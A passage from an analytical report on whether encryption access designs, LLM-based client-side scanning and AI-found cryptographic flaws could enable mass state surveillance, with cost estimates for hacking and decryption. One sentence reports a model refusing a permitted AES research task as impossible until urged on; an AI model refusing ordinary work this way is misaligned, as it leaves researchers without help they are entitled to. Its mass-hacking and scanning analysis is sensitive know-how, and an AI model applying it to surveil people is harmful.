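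If 10% of people used an assistant, the state could obtain 19% of the example country's messages, or 380 million a day, from the assistants' servers. This holds even if every chat were end-to-end encrypted and had only two members. The real figure would be lower if assistant users mostly talk to each other or use the assistant on only a few chats.

Careful users therefore have limited control over their exposure. Signal warns that its screen protection on Windows applies only to the user's own computer, and a correspondent can turn theirs off. Knodel and colleagues recommend that companies consider consent from the whole group, but this is hard to arrange when membership changes. Blocking assistants by default on everyone's phone is more practical because it protects people whose friends never check their settings.

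### Conversations with chatbots

The company that runs an ordinary chatbot is the recipient of users' messages, so encrypting them in transit doesn't stop it from reading them. Chatbot logs may also reveal more than messages to friends, since people describe symptoms, legal troubles and half-formed plans in enough detail to get a useful answer. Lawsuits can bring these logs into court, and *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* cites the New York Times's case against OpenAI as one that could expose intimate fragments of millions of people's conversations.

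Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, objects to the way AI companies search these conversations for misuse. In an interview published in November 2026, he described a system that scores everything users do for "badness" and sends the worst cases to human reviewers (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*). This is the same two-stage triage as in the cost estimate, except that a company runs it on its own customers. A government that gained access to the scores would not have to build the first stage itself.

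Marlinspike would rather monitor the models than the users. Companies would train narrow models, each able to spot one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to test the general-purpose ones. These tests could reveal a model that tends to deceive people or help with weapons. They would be less useful against a person who splits a harmful plan into many innocent-looking questions, because the model may behave properly each time and the pattern shows only in the user's history.

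Marlinspike also runs a private alternative called Confer, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Confer is open source and processes conversations in trusted hardware (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*). Meta announced a similar text-only service, Incognito Chat, in May 2026. It uses protected AMD and Nvidia chips to keep conversations from Meta's own administrators (*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, 2026).

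An auditor should list chatbots designed to hide conversations from their provider separately from ordinary ones. If the hardware and software work as promised, a legal order to the provider will produce account details but no conversations. Someone watching the network might still infer topics from the size and timing of the replies, unless the service disguises both.

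## Testing whether an access proposal could be used on everyone

A mechanism that opens one suspect's encrypted messages may work just as well on everyone's. In the example country, opening a day's 2 billion messages would cost about $3 in computing under one design and $2 trillion under another. An assessor can compare designs by asking the same four questions about each.

1. What does the millionth decryption cost? The price of building the system matters little, because a state pays it once. If each further message costs almost nothing to open, cost won't stop officials from opening them all.
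2. Can outsiders see how often the state uses it? Journalists and opposition parties can object to mass use only if they know about it.
3. Who can refuse? A company, a judge or the phone's owner may be able to block a request. A check by another office of the same government is weaker.
4. Does it work on past messages? If so, a state can record everyone's encrypted traffic now and choose whom to read later, perhaps under a different government.

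The answers should describe what the mechanism makes possible, whatever the current rules on its use.

### Orders to withhold encryption

The simplest way to get readable data is to make a company hold the keys. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue technical capability notices. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes them as secret orders to change a service so that the state can use its surveillance powers on it.

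The best-known notice went to Apple. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts a user's iCloud backups, photos and notes with keys created on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot open them. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys. In February 2025, after receiving the notice, Apple withdrew the feature from British users, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

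Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. That August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times then reported a second order, issued in September. It applied only to British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

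On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the contents are still secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice and the Investigatory Powers* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, found that new British users still could not turn the feature on as of November 21. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had not set a deadline.

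If Apple holds the keys, opening another account takes little more than the staff time to process the request. The government argues that strict safeguards apply and that it never has direct access to a company's systems. If so, Apple's employees can question or contest a request that covers too many people. This limits access less than having no keys would, because a company can automate the handling of requests. Access also includes past messages, since a backup may contain years of them.

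The case shows how little outsiders may learn about such an order. The government first argued that even the existence of Apple's lawsuit should be secret, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Because officials would neither confirm nor deny the notice, the tribunal planned at one point to hear the case on "assumed facts" (Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*). In February 2026 Britain's information regulator decided that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information about the notice (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). The judgment also quotes a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. The public now knows that the notice exists but still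 cannot learn how many accounts the police have opened.

### Key escrow

In key escrow, someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. The Clipper chip of 1993, which manufacturers could adopt voluntarily, worked as follows according to Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, a study of access designs by a researcher at Yale:

1. Two phones agreed on a fresh key for the call and scrambled it with that key.
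2. Each chip also sent a small package, the "law enforcement access field", which contained the call's key, locked with a key unique to the chip, and the chip's identification number. A key common to all the chips protected the package.
3. Police who tapped the line used the common key to read the chip's number.
4. Two government agencies each held part of that chip's unique key, and supplied their parts in response to a lawful request.
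5. The police combined the parts, recovered the call's key and listened.

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way for users to forge the package and stop the police from listening, but nobody found a flaw that exposed the calls. This is weak evidence that escrow is safe, because few people ever used the chip. The plan failed because of opposition from the public and from companies that expected to lose foreign customers.

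Splitting the key between two agencies slows the police only while the agencies release keys one at a time. The unique keys for 50 million phones, at ten bytes each, would fit in 500 megabytes, so a government could copy them all onto a memory stick. Opening a message would then take only a brief calculation. If one processor core opens 10,000 messages a second, opening the country's 2 billion daily messages would take 56 hours of processor time. At an assumed 5 cents an hour, that is about $3 a day, which is negligible compared with the cost of reading the messages.

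*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) points out that someone can misuse a stolen decryption key without leaving any detectable trace. The police could also decrypt old recordings, because the phone's unique key unlocks the package attached to every call it has made.

*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Schneier and Matthew Green, is the standard critique of escrow. Many modern messaging apps use forward secrecy, in which phones agree on temporary keys and then delete them, so someone who later breaks into a phone or server cannot use its keys to open old messages. The report explains that exceptional access would force developers to reverse this practice. It also warns that new access requirements would have unforeseen effects across millions of connected apps and services. A store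 of keys would also attract foreign spies and criminals, and a thief who copied it could read messages with as little effort as the state.

### Adding a silent participant

In a 2018 essay for Lawfare, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a way to avoid a central store of keys. Messaging companies run the directories that phones use to look up which keys belong to a chat. With a warrant, the police would ask the company to add a police key to a suspect's chat and hide the usual notice that someone had joined. The participants' phones would then encrypt an extra copy of each message for the police.

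Levy and Robinson compared adding the police to a chat with attaching crocodile clips to a phone line, as police once did. The comparison is fair for one suspect, but someone had to go out and attach each clip, while a company could add the police to every chat by changing its software. The extra copies would cost very little to send and store.

The company can refuse, or limit the number of chats it opens. The method doesn't work on past messages, because phones encrypt a copy for the police only after the company has added the police to the chat. It is harder to judge whether anyone would detect the access. Everyone installs the same app, so a researcher who takes it apart might find the code that hides the extra participant. Some apps also let users compare codes based on their keys. Either check could reveal that the capability exists, but wouldn't show how many chats the police had joined.

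Levy and Robinson wanted any such system to be transparent. According to Martin, they argued that its details would probably become public anyway and that criminals would not simply switch services as a result. Their position is hard to reconcile with the British government's later insistence that even confirming the existence of Apple's notice would damage national security.

*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021), by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, proposes a way to make the number of uses public. Each interception would require an entry in a public log, and each entry could cover only one device. A board would check that every entry had a genuine warrant naming someone suspected of a serious crime, and would have the legal power to stop abuse. Monitoring everyone in the example country would take at least 50 million entries, far too many to go unnoticed. The log would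 not prevent mass surveillance by a government willing to do it openly, but it would make secret mass surveillance much harder.

### Access only with the phone in hand

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist, designed a system in 2018 that would work on one seized phone at a time. It was among four "middle ground" proposals presented at a workshop that year, according to Stanford CIS (2018). Monteiro describes the main steps:

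1. The phone stores its own unlocking key in a protected part of its hardware, so no central store holds the keys of millions of phones.
2. The police seize the phone and must keep it for a set period before the mechanism will respond.
3. They show the manufacturer their legal authority, and the manufacturer supplies a code that works only on that phone.
4. The phone displays a notice when it starts, so the owner can later see that someone tried to unlock it.

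The waiting period prevents an officer from secretly unlocking a phone while its owner is briefly away. Requiring physical possession also limits mass use. At two hours per phone, the 700 officers in the cost estimate could open 2,450 phones a day and would need 56 years to open all 50 million.

The design offers less protection when the target is a particular group. The same 700 officers would need just over two days to open the phones of 5,000 people arrested at a demonstration. Each phone would also expose messages from everyone its owner had talked to, and the contents could go back years. Language models could then read all of it.

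The cost per message is therefore a misleading measure here, because the limit comes from having to find and hold each phone. Two hours of an officer's time cost $100 at Bankston and Soltani's rate, so a phone that holds only the 14,600 messages its owner sent in a year would yield them for less than a cent each.

The main security dispute is about the manufacturer's keys, which Savage compared to the keys companies already use to approve software updates. Matthew Green replied that companies use those keys only occasionally, while police requests would arrive all the time, so more employees would need access to the unlocking keys. Savage suggested requiring several employees to approve each use and keeping records that auditors could check. Mayank Varia, another cryptographer, suggested handling police requests on the same schedule as software updates, which Monteiro thinks would weaken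 Green's objection.

In a related design by the software developer Ray Ozzie, the police would photograph a code on the seized phone's screen, send it to the manufacturer and type in the reply. The cryptographer Eran Tromer noticed a more specific flaw in this design. A criminal could let the police seize a fake phone that displayed the code from someone else's stolen phone. When the police typed in the reply, the fake phone would pass it to the criminal. Savage outlined possible fixes but did not build them into his own design, which he presented as preliminary research.

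Monteiro also describes a variant that takes the decision away from the manufacturer. After courts or other custodians approve a request, the police must find the owners of randomly chosen devices and get their help to unlock the phone. This would make mass use laborious and hard to hide, but the designers accept that it would fail if the police could coerce the custodians and silence the chosen owners.

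### Opening a random fraction of messages

*Translucent Cryptography* (Bellare and Rivest, 1999) proposed letting the government open a fixed fraction, *p*, of all messages, chosen at random. Congress might set *p*. If *p* were 0.4, police who recorded 100 encrypted conversations could open about 40, and the senders would not know which ones.

The version for *p* = ½ works as follows, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number:

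1. Everyone agrees on a number *g* and a number *U*, chosen so that nobody knows the exponent that turns *g* into *U*.
2. The government publishes two public keys, *V*₁ and *V*₂, where *V*₂ = *V*₁ × *U*. It knows the secret exponent *x* of only one of them, meaning that the key equals *g*ˣ.
3. For each message key *s*, the sender's device picks one of the two public keys at random, picks a random number *y*, and attaches the pair (*g*ʸ, *s* × *V*ʸ).
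4. If the device happened to pick the key whose exponent the government knows, the government can divide the second number by the first raised to the power *x*. This gives *s*, which opens the message. Otherwise it learns nothing.

The government cannot learn both exponents, because their difference would be the exponent of *U*, which nobody can compute. Bellare and Rivest extend the method to other fractions. Cao and Liu (2014), in *A Note on the Bellare-Rivest Protocol for Translucent Cryptography*, dispute that the protocol would let the government open part of the traffic.

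If the scheme works as intended, it limits the share of messages the state can read but not the number of people it can watch. At *p* = 0.02, the lowest value Bellare and Rivest mention, the state could open 40 million of the example country's messages a day at almost no cost. The chance of opening at least one of *k* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, if the device makes a new random choice for each message:

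| Number of revealing messages someone sends | Chance that the state can open at least one, at *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 300 | Almost 100% |

A plotter who mentions the plan in only five messages would probably escape detection, while the state could identify almost anyone who criticises the government every day. The scheme protects dissenters much less than it would have in 1999, because machines can now read such a large sample.

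The scheme can technically be used without a warrant, although Bellare and Rivest intended it for authorised wiretaps and suggest that it could require several agencies to cooperate. It also works on recorded messages, and outsiders cannot count how many the state has opened. Bellare and Rivest admit two further weaknesses, which are that users can encrypt a message again before sending it and that a later government could raise *p*. They offered the scheme to widen the debate, and Rivest later co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats* with fourteen others.

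### Making every decryption expensive

In 2018, Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed a design that uses cost as the safeguard. They argued that police have little reason to limit their targets unless surveillance is expensive enough to make them choose. They called the design "crumple zones", after the parts of a car that give way in a crash to protect the passengers.

Each message has its own temporary key, which is just weak enough for someone to find by an enormous search. The recipient already has the key and doesn't need to search. Every extra unknown bit doubles the average number of guesses, so designers can set the cost of a search fairly precisely. Wright and Varia based part of the search on the calculation that Bitcoin miners perform, because the mining industry provides good evidence of what that calculation costs.

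A state would first have to spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars solving a "gatekeeper" puzzle meant to keep out criminals. Opening each message would then cost between $1,000 and $1 million, according to Monteiro's summary. At $1,000 each, opening the example country's 2 billion daily messages would cost $2 trillion a day, compared with about $3 under escrow. The small language model could read about 670 million messages for the $1,000 it would take to open one.

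This is the only design here in which opening messages remains costly even if every official is willing to break the law. But it doesn't require a judge or company to agree, and nobody outside the state can see what it has opened. Green and colleagues call the idea theoretically elegant but doubt that police would accept such costs in legitimate cases. If a court approved a request to read a kidnapper's last 500 messages, the police would have to spend at least $500,000.

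#### Computing gets cheaper

The limit also weakens over time. Suppose the price of the necessary computing halves every two years:

| Years after sending | Cost to open one message | Cost to open one day's messages from the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $2 trillion |
| 10 | $31 | $63 billion |
| 20 | $1 | $2 billion |
| 30 | 3 cents | $61 million |

After 20 years, a state could open everything one person had sent in a year for about $14,000. It would have to record and store the messages now, but storing text is cheap. The halving time is an assumption. Progress in chips designed for the puzzle could shorten it, and a slowdown in chip-making could lengthen it.

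Designers can make the puzzle harder for new messages. Varia told GCN (2018), a trade publication on government technology, that the gatekeeper puzzle might change every year or two. But nobody can strengthen the encryption on a message that an agency has already copied. A 20-year-old who joins a protest movement may be running for office by the time an agency can afford to decrypt their old messages.

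#### AI can spend a small quota well

A price limit restricts how many messages a state opens, but it doesn't protect the most important ones. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on decryption and each message costs $1,000 to open. It can open 100,000 messages a year, or about 274 a day. If 1,000 of the country's 2 billion daily messages discuss plans for a strike, an agency picking messages at random would find one of them about every 20 years.

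Metadata would let the agency choose messages much better, because software and a language model could pick out likely organisers, such as people who contact many workplaces shortly before meetings. If one in ten of the chosen messages is then relevant, the agency will read 27 messages about the strike every day. It could instead open 500 messages from each of the 200 most likely organisers. It has to open a message only once, even if the message was sent to a group of 300 people.

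The quota would still protect most people from having their messages read. It would protect a political movement less, because a few well-chosen messages can reveal what the leaders are planning. Any numerical limit has this weakness, including a limit on the number of warrants.

Wright and Varia's *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* applies the same idea to records of internet traffic. A provider would encrypt each record so that opening it costs a chosen amount, high enough to make mass analysis too expensive while still allowing ordinary investigations. This would protect stored records but help less against a state that observes the traffic itself, since the network needs addresses to deliver messages.

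### Access with a public audit

Green and colleagues set out to make secret or unlimited use mathematically impossible without making legitimate use expensive. Their system has three kinds of participants, namely users, the police and a judge, and it relies on a public ledger that nobody can secretly edit:

1. The police define a set of messages, for example by sender, recipient or other metadata, and ask the judge for a digital warrant.
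2. The judge approves or rejects it.
3. To activate an approved warrant, the police post two things on the ledger: a proof that the warrant obeys a global policy set in advance, and some information about the warrant for the public.
4. Before sending a message, a user's phone fetches the latest posting. It then sends two locked copies of the message.
5. The recipient opens one copy in the normal way. The police can open the other only if an active warrant covers the message. If none does, they learn nothing from it.

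The ledger holds no decryption keys, so breaking into it would not reveal any messages. The global policy can limit the number of targets, the number of messages or the kinds of data. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the mathematics should make the key useless unless the warrant follows the policy and leaves an audit trail.

This version works only on messages sent after the police activate the warrant, but police often want earlier ones, for instance after an attack. Green and colleagues designed a second version for past messages, but it depends on a tool called extractable witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with proof of a stated fact can open it. Here the fact would be that the police had published a valid warrant. A general form of this tool probably does not exist. Green and colleagues also proved that any system that opens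 past messages with the same guarantees would yield a form of the tool. They conclude that systems for reading past messages may be inherently prone to abuse.

An assessor should pay most attention to the global policy, because decryption takes few resources. A limit of 1,000 targets a year would exclude 99.998% of the example country's people. But a warrant can also cover a class of messages defined by metadata, so a loose policy might allow one warrant for a whole city. The only information published might then be a single line on the ledger. The system enforces whatever policy its founders choose, and a government that wanted a higher limit could demand one.

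Green and colleagues call the system abuse-resistant rather than abuse-proof, and they don't propose it for real use. A corrupt judge and corrupt police could still collude, but they would have to stay within the policy and publish the required information. Determined criminals could also encrypt their messages separately first, which defeats most of the designs discussed so far.

### Scanning on the user's own device

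Client-side scanning leaves the encryption between phones intact. Software on the user's device checks messages before encryption or after decryption and reports matches, so the state doesn't need a key.

Apple announced such a system in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse. Software on the phone would have matched the fingerprints of photos bound for iCloud. After about 30 matches, Apple's servers would have checked the images again and a person would have reviewed them. Within 48 hours of getting the fingerprinting code, researchers made harmless images that matched others and altered images slightly to avoid a match. Apple replied that its second check would catch false matches, but later abandoned the plan.

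With a language model, the process could work as follows:

1. Officials write a description of what they want to find, such as "messages that offer to sell drugs".
2. The operating system's maker sends the description to every phone.
3. A model on the phone compares each message with the description.
4. If a message fits, the phone sends a report. All the messages travel in encrypted form as usual.

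The model would read messages on the owner's phone, as with the phone assistants that Matthew Green worried about, so each additional message would cost the state nothing unless the model flagged it. The state also wouldn't need to collect everyone's messages in one place, which is often the hardest part of mass reading. Even a phone too weak to run a full assistant might be able to run the model, because sorting messages takes far less ability than answering questions about them.

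A description in words is also far easier to change than a list of fingerprints. Officials need examples of a new kind of image before they can search for it, but they can search for a new kind of conversation just by replacing "sell drugs" with "organise a strike". If the instructions are secret, the phone's owner cannot tell that they have changed. The same software could also search old chats stored on the phone. The company that controls the operating system can refuse to install the scanner or to change its instructions, but the owner may have no say.

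False alarms would still be a serious problem. Even if the model wrongly reported only one message in a million, it would report 2,000 innocent messages a day in the example country.

*Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 report by fourteen researchers, many of whom had worked on *Keys Under Doormats*, argues that scanning is more insidious than key escrow. Escrow was at least meant to be used with a warrant against specific people. The researchers objected to "bulk scanning of everyone's private data, all the time, without warrant or suspicion", as Monteiro quotes them. They also argued that democratic societies make searches expensive and that Apple's system would have made them cheap, a concern that applies even more to language models.

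Since 2022 the EU has considered client-side scanning as part of a proposed law against child sexual abuse, and critics call the proposal "Chat Control". Monteiro reports that by early 2026 negotiators had removed the wording that would have made such scanning mandatory. Some critics fear that officials could bring the requirement back through other provisions when they implement the law. An assessor should therefore check whether a company could meet all its duties under the final text without scanning encrypted chats, because heavy fines may leave a company little choice about a "voluntary" measure.

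### Would a secure access system still invade privacy?

Most opponents of exceptional access argue that it makes everyone less safe, because thieves and foreign spies could exploit it. Monteiro accepts this argument but considers it incomplete. If researchers built a system that only authorised officials could use, people who had objected only on security grounds would no longer have an objection. Yet every phone would contain a mechanism for reading its owner's messages, including the phones of people nobody suspected of anything.

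In one thought experiment, Monteiro combines a law requiring a mechanism like Savage's on every phone with a law banning the police from buying tools to hack phones. The ban might shrink the market for secret software flaws enough to make phones safer overall. If privacy meant only security, the two laws together would count as expanding privacy, even though they gave the state a way into every phone.

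Apple's scanning plan is a real example. Mihir Bellare and David Forsyth, two experts whose assessments Apple published, concluded that it protected privacy better than scanning photos on a server. Bellare had helped design the random-fraction scheme two decades earlier. *Bugs in Our Pockets* did not claim that the plan was less secure than server scanning. In Monteiro's view, the report's deepest objection was to searching everyone constantly without suspicion, which is an objection about privacy and power.

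Designers of access systems had already answered some earlier critics:

- Some regard surveillance as inevitable and would rather limit it with cryptography than trust agencies to behave.
- Wright and Varia argue that high costs would restore the balance that existed when searches were physical.
- Green and colleagues distinguish whether a system can be safe from whether a country should adopt it, and address only safety.
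- Others argue that research helps people to reject bad proposals. Critics reply that it makes experts look divided, and a US attorney general did cite Ozzie's design in a speech in support of access.

Wright and Varia's reply comes closest to answering Monteiro's objection, because a high price limits how many people a state can monitor even when the system is perfectly secure. The argument that surveillance is inevitable is weaker, because even if a state will always watch some people, it doesn't follow that it must be able to watch everyone.

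Monteiro deliberately doesn't define what privacy includes beyond security, so a legislator can't use the argument to decide which designs to reject. A design's capacity to be used on everyone is a good candidate for part of that definition. A supporter of access could object that phone companies have long been able to tap any line, and that most people accept this. But people came to accept it when the police had too few listeners to tap more than a small share of the lines.

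### The designs compared

The table assumes that each system works as its designers intended and that the state can already record encrypted traffic.

| Design | Cost of the millionth decryption | Can outsiders see how often the state uses it? | Who can refuse? | Does it work on past messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to withhold encryption (UK and Apple) | Close to nothing, plus company staff time | No | The company, by contesting the order or a request; judges | Yes, on anything the company stores |
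| Key escrow (Clipper) | Close to nothing | No | The agencies that hold the keys | Yes |
| Silent participant (Levy and Robinson) | Close to nothing | No, unless a public log lists every device | The messaging company | No |
| Phone in hand (Savage) | Hours of police work per phone | Partly; each owner sees a notice | The manufacturer | Yes, on anything still on the phone |
| Random fraction (Bellare and Rivest) | Close to nothing | No | Nobody, unless several agencies must cooperate | Yes, on the same fraction |
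| Crumple zones (Wright and Varia) | $1,000 to $1 million per message, falling over time | No | Nobody | Yes, and more cheaply each year |
| Public audit, version for future messages (Green and colleagues) | Close to nothing | Yes, as far as the published information allows | The judge; the global policy also blocks requests | No |
| Client-side scanning with a language model | Close to nothing; the owner's phone does the work | No, unless the law requires publication | The maker of the operating system | Yes, if it scans stored chats |

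## Checking whether AI can get past encryption

AI can help a state get past encryption by breaking into phones, where messages are readable, or by finding weaknesses in the mathematics that scrambles messages in transit. AI is probably making phone hacking cheaper, although hacking a whole country's phones would still be hard to hide. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat.

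### Why hacking has been a targeted tool

Software that takes control of a phone can copy its messages no matter how strongly the messaging app encrypts them. To install such software without the owner's help, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the phone's makers haven't fixed. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so an exploit often has to combine several flaws.

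Few people can do this work, so they charge a lot for it. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones, up from $3 million five years earlier. An exploit also stops working once the maker learns of the flaw and phones install the fix. In 2019 WhatsApp noticed that someone was using a flaw in its calling feature to install spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. WhatsApp fixed the flaw and warned roughly 1,400 people.

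The risk of discovery limits mass hacking more than the price of an exploit does, because one can work on millions of phones. Suppose an exploit costs $6 million, and each hacked phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the exploit, for instance because the owner takes the phone to a security researcher.

| Phones hacked with one exploit | Exploit cost per phone | Chance that someone discovers it |
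|---|---|---|
| 100 | $60,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | $6,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | $600 | 63% |
| 100,000 | $60 | Almost 100% |

Each exploit would work on an average of 10,000 phones, so hacking all 50 million phones in the example country would use up about 5,000 exploits. That would cost $30 billion, or $600 per inhabitant. An agency with one or two exploits is better off saving them for the people it most wants to watch.

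An attacker can get messages from many phones at once by compromising a supplier they all rely on. In 2020 French police got into EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones popular with criminals, and installed software that copied messages from tens of thousands of handsets. A state that could do the same to a large phone maker's update system wouldn't need thousands of exploits.

### The 2014 case for lawful hacking

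Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued in *Lawful Hacking* (2014) that police should wiretap suspects by using flaws that already exist, instead of having companies build access into their products. Built-in access adds a new weakness to everyone's software. In 2004 and 2005, for example, intruders used the wiretapping functions of Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Using existing flaws adds no new weakness, and the effort it takes for each target discourages the police from doing it to everyone.

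The main objection is that police who rely on flaws have a reason to keep them secret, which leaves everyone else exposed. Bellovin and colleagues therefore wanted the police to report flaws to the makers. Fixes take time to reach people's phones, so the police could often still use a flaw after reporting it. Governments have not fully adopted this proposal. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) says that the US process for deciding whether to disclose flaws leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

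AI could upset this compromise in two ways. It could make exploits plentiful, which would reduce the police's need for built-in access but also lower the cost that has kept hacking targeted. Or it could help companies fix nearly all the security flaws in their products, which would make hacking harder and probably lead the police to press again for built-in access.

### Whether AI makes mass hacking affordable

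Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview on a wide range of software in 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit flaws by itself in almost every program tested. These programs included several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other software uses to encrypt data. The flaws in these libraries were programming mistakes that could let an attacker break the encryption without solving the mathematics behind it.

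This is strong evidence that AI can find many flaws, but it doesn't show that the model can remotely take over an up-to-date phone without the owner noticing, which is what brokers pay millions for. Brokers' prices would be a useful check. A sharp fall would suggest that buyers had found a cheaper source, while a further rise might mean that phone makers were fixing flaws faster than attackers could find them.

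If AI cut the cost of an exploit from $6 million to $100,000, the 5,000 exploits needed to hack the whole example country would cost $500 million, or $10 per inhabitant. Many governments could afford that, but the state would get caught about 5,000 times. Cheap exploits would therefore suit a government that doesn't mind its citizens knowing about the hacking. They would also suit one with a longer list of targets than before. It could hack 10,000 activists with a few exploits and replace each one as it was lost.

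Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, and could then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government might use such an AI to list everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never openly said so. If Amodei is right, encryption would no longer limit mass reading, because the AI could take plaintext from the computers it broke into. But Amodei was describing a future AI, and assumed that attackers would stay ahead of defenders.

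Defenders can use the same tools, and they have some advantages over attackers. A phone maker has the source code, can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and can protect a billion phones with one update. An attacker has to find a flaw that the maker's own AI missed. These tools may favour defence in the long run, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and each fix removes one.

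The transition could still be dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that models now find so many bugs that the people who confirm and fix them struggle to keep up. A fix also has to reach the phone, and makers stop updating old models after some years. If 20% of phones in the example country no longer got updates, a state could hack those 10 million phones through publicly known flaws, and discovery would cost it nothing because no fix would follow. It could then read 36% of all two-person chats, since either person's phone would do, and 89% of ten-person groups. (This assumes that people with old phones are spread evenly through the population.)

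Longer support for old phones and a legal limit on how many phones the police may hack in a year would help these people, but better encryption would not help any of them.

### Which parts of encryption are most exposed to new mathematics

A messaging app first uses public-key cryptography to let two phones agree on a secret key. It then uses that key in a symmetric cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), to scramble the messages. Someone who can break the public-key part gets the key and can read the messages, however strong the symmetric cipher is.

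The public-key part of encryption is more vulnerable to a mathematical discovery than ciphers such as AES. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse, and mathematicians know only a few suitable ones. RSA, for instance, would fail if someone found a fast way to split large numbers into their prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which most messaging apps use, relies on a different problem of the same general kind. John D. Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that ciphers such as AES have much less mathematical structure. They mix data in deliberately messy ways, which leaves less for an attacker with a new theorem to exploit.

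AI's record so far fits this pattern fairly well. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had developed, one on a public-key scheme and one on a weakened version of AES. Each cost about $100,000 in computing.

The public-key scheme was HAWK, which produces digital signatures to prove who sent a message. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards body, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, and used it to halve the strength of the keys. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. At a million operations a second, recovering a key would take just over three days instead of 585,000 years.

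The model took about 60 hours, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices. Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, and nobody was using the scheme yet. Its designers withdrew it from the competition.

The AES result was more modest. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only on a seven-round version. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but the attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing. The example country would need over ten billion billion years to send that many.

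The model at first declined to work on AES on the grounds that an improvement was impossible, and the researcher had to urge it on. It then found the attack in about a week, but two people needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Checking would slow down a spy less than an academic, because a spy can test whether an attack works in practice by seeing whether it recovers a key.

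Other models can do some of this work too. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a benchmark of 191 tasks. Five models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes that people already knew how to break, and 6 to 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. One of the five was GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, so the companies that run the leading models can't control all such research by restricting access to them.

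### An attack too large to run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes how a future quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA using new methods that an internal version of Claude found. Both are among the standards that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

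The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, had seen the results in advance. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel calculated the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The panel called the attack "galactic", a computer science term for a method that is better in theory but far too slow to use. It found no new attack for ordinary computers and no quantum improvement against lattices with less internal structure.

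The result still matters for messages that must stay secret for decades. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but doesn't know whether they could ever make it practical. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards' mathematics over the long run.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis means for ciphers

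A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard it is to solve a problem called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a solver must set *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of short conditions. The hypothesis stated that the time to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially, as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of *n*. OpenAI's machine-checked proof and a separate one from Anthropic showed that a faster algorithm exists, with an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

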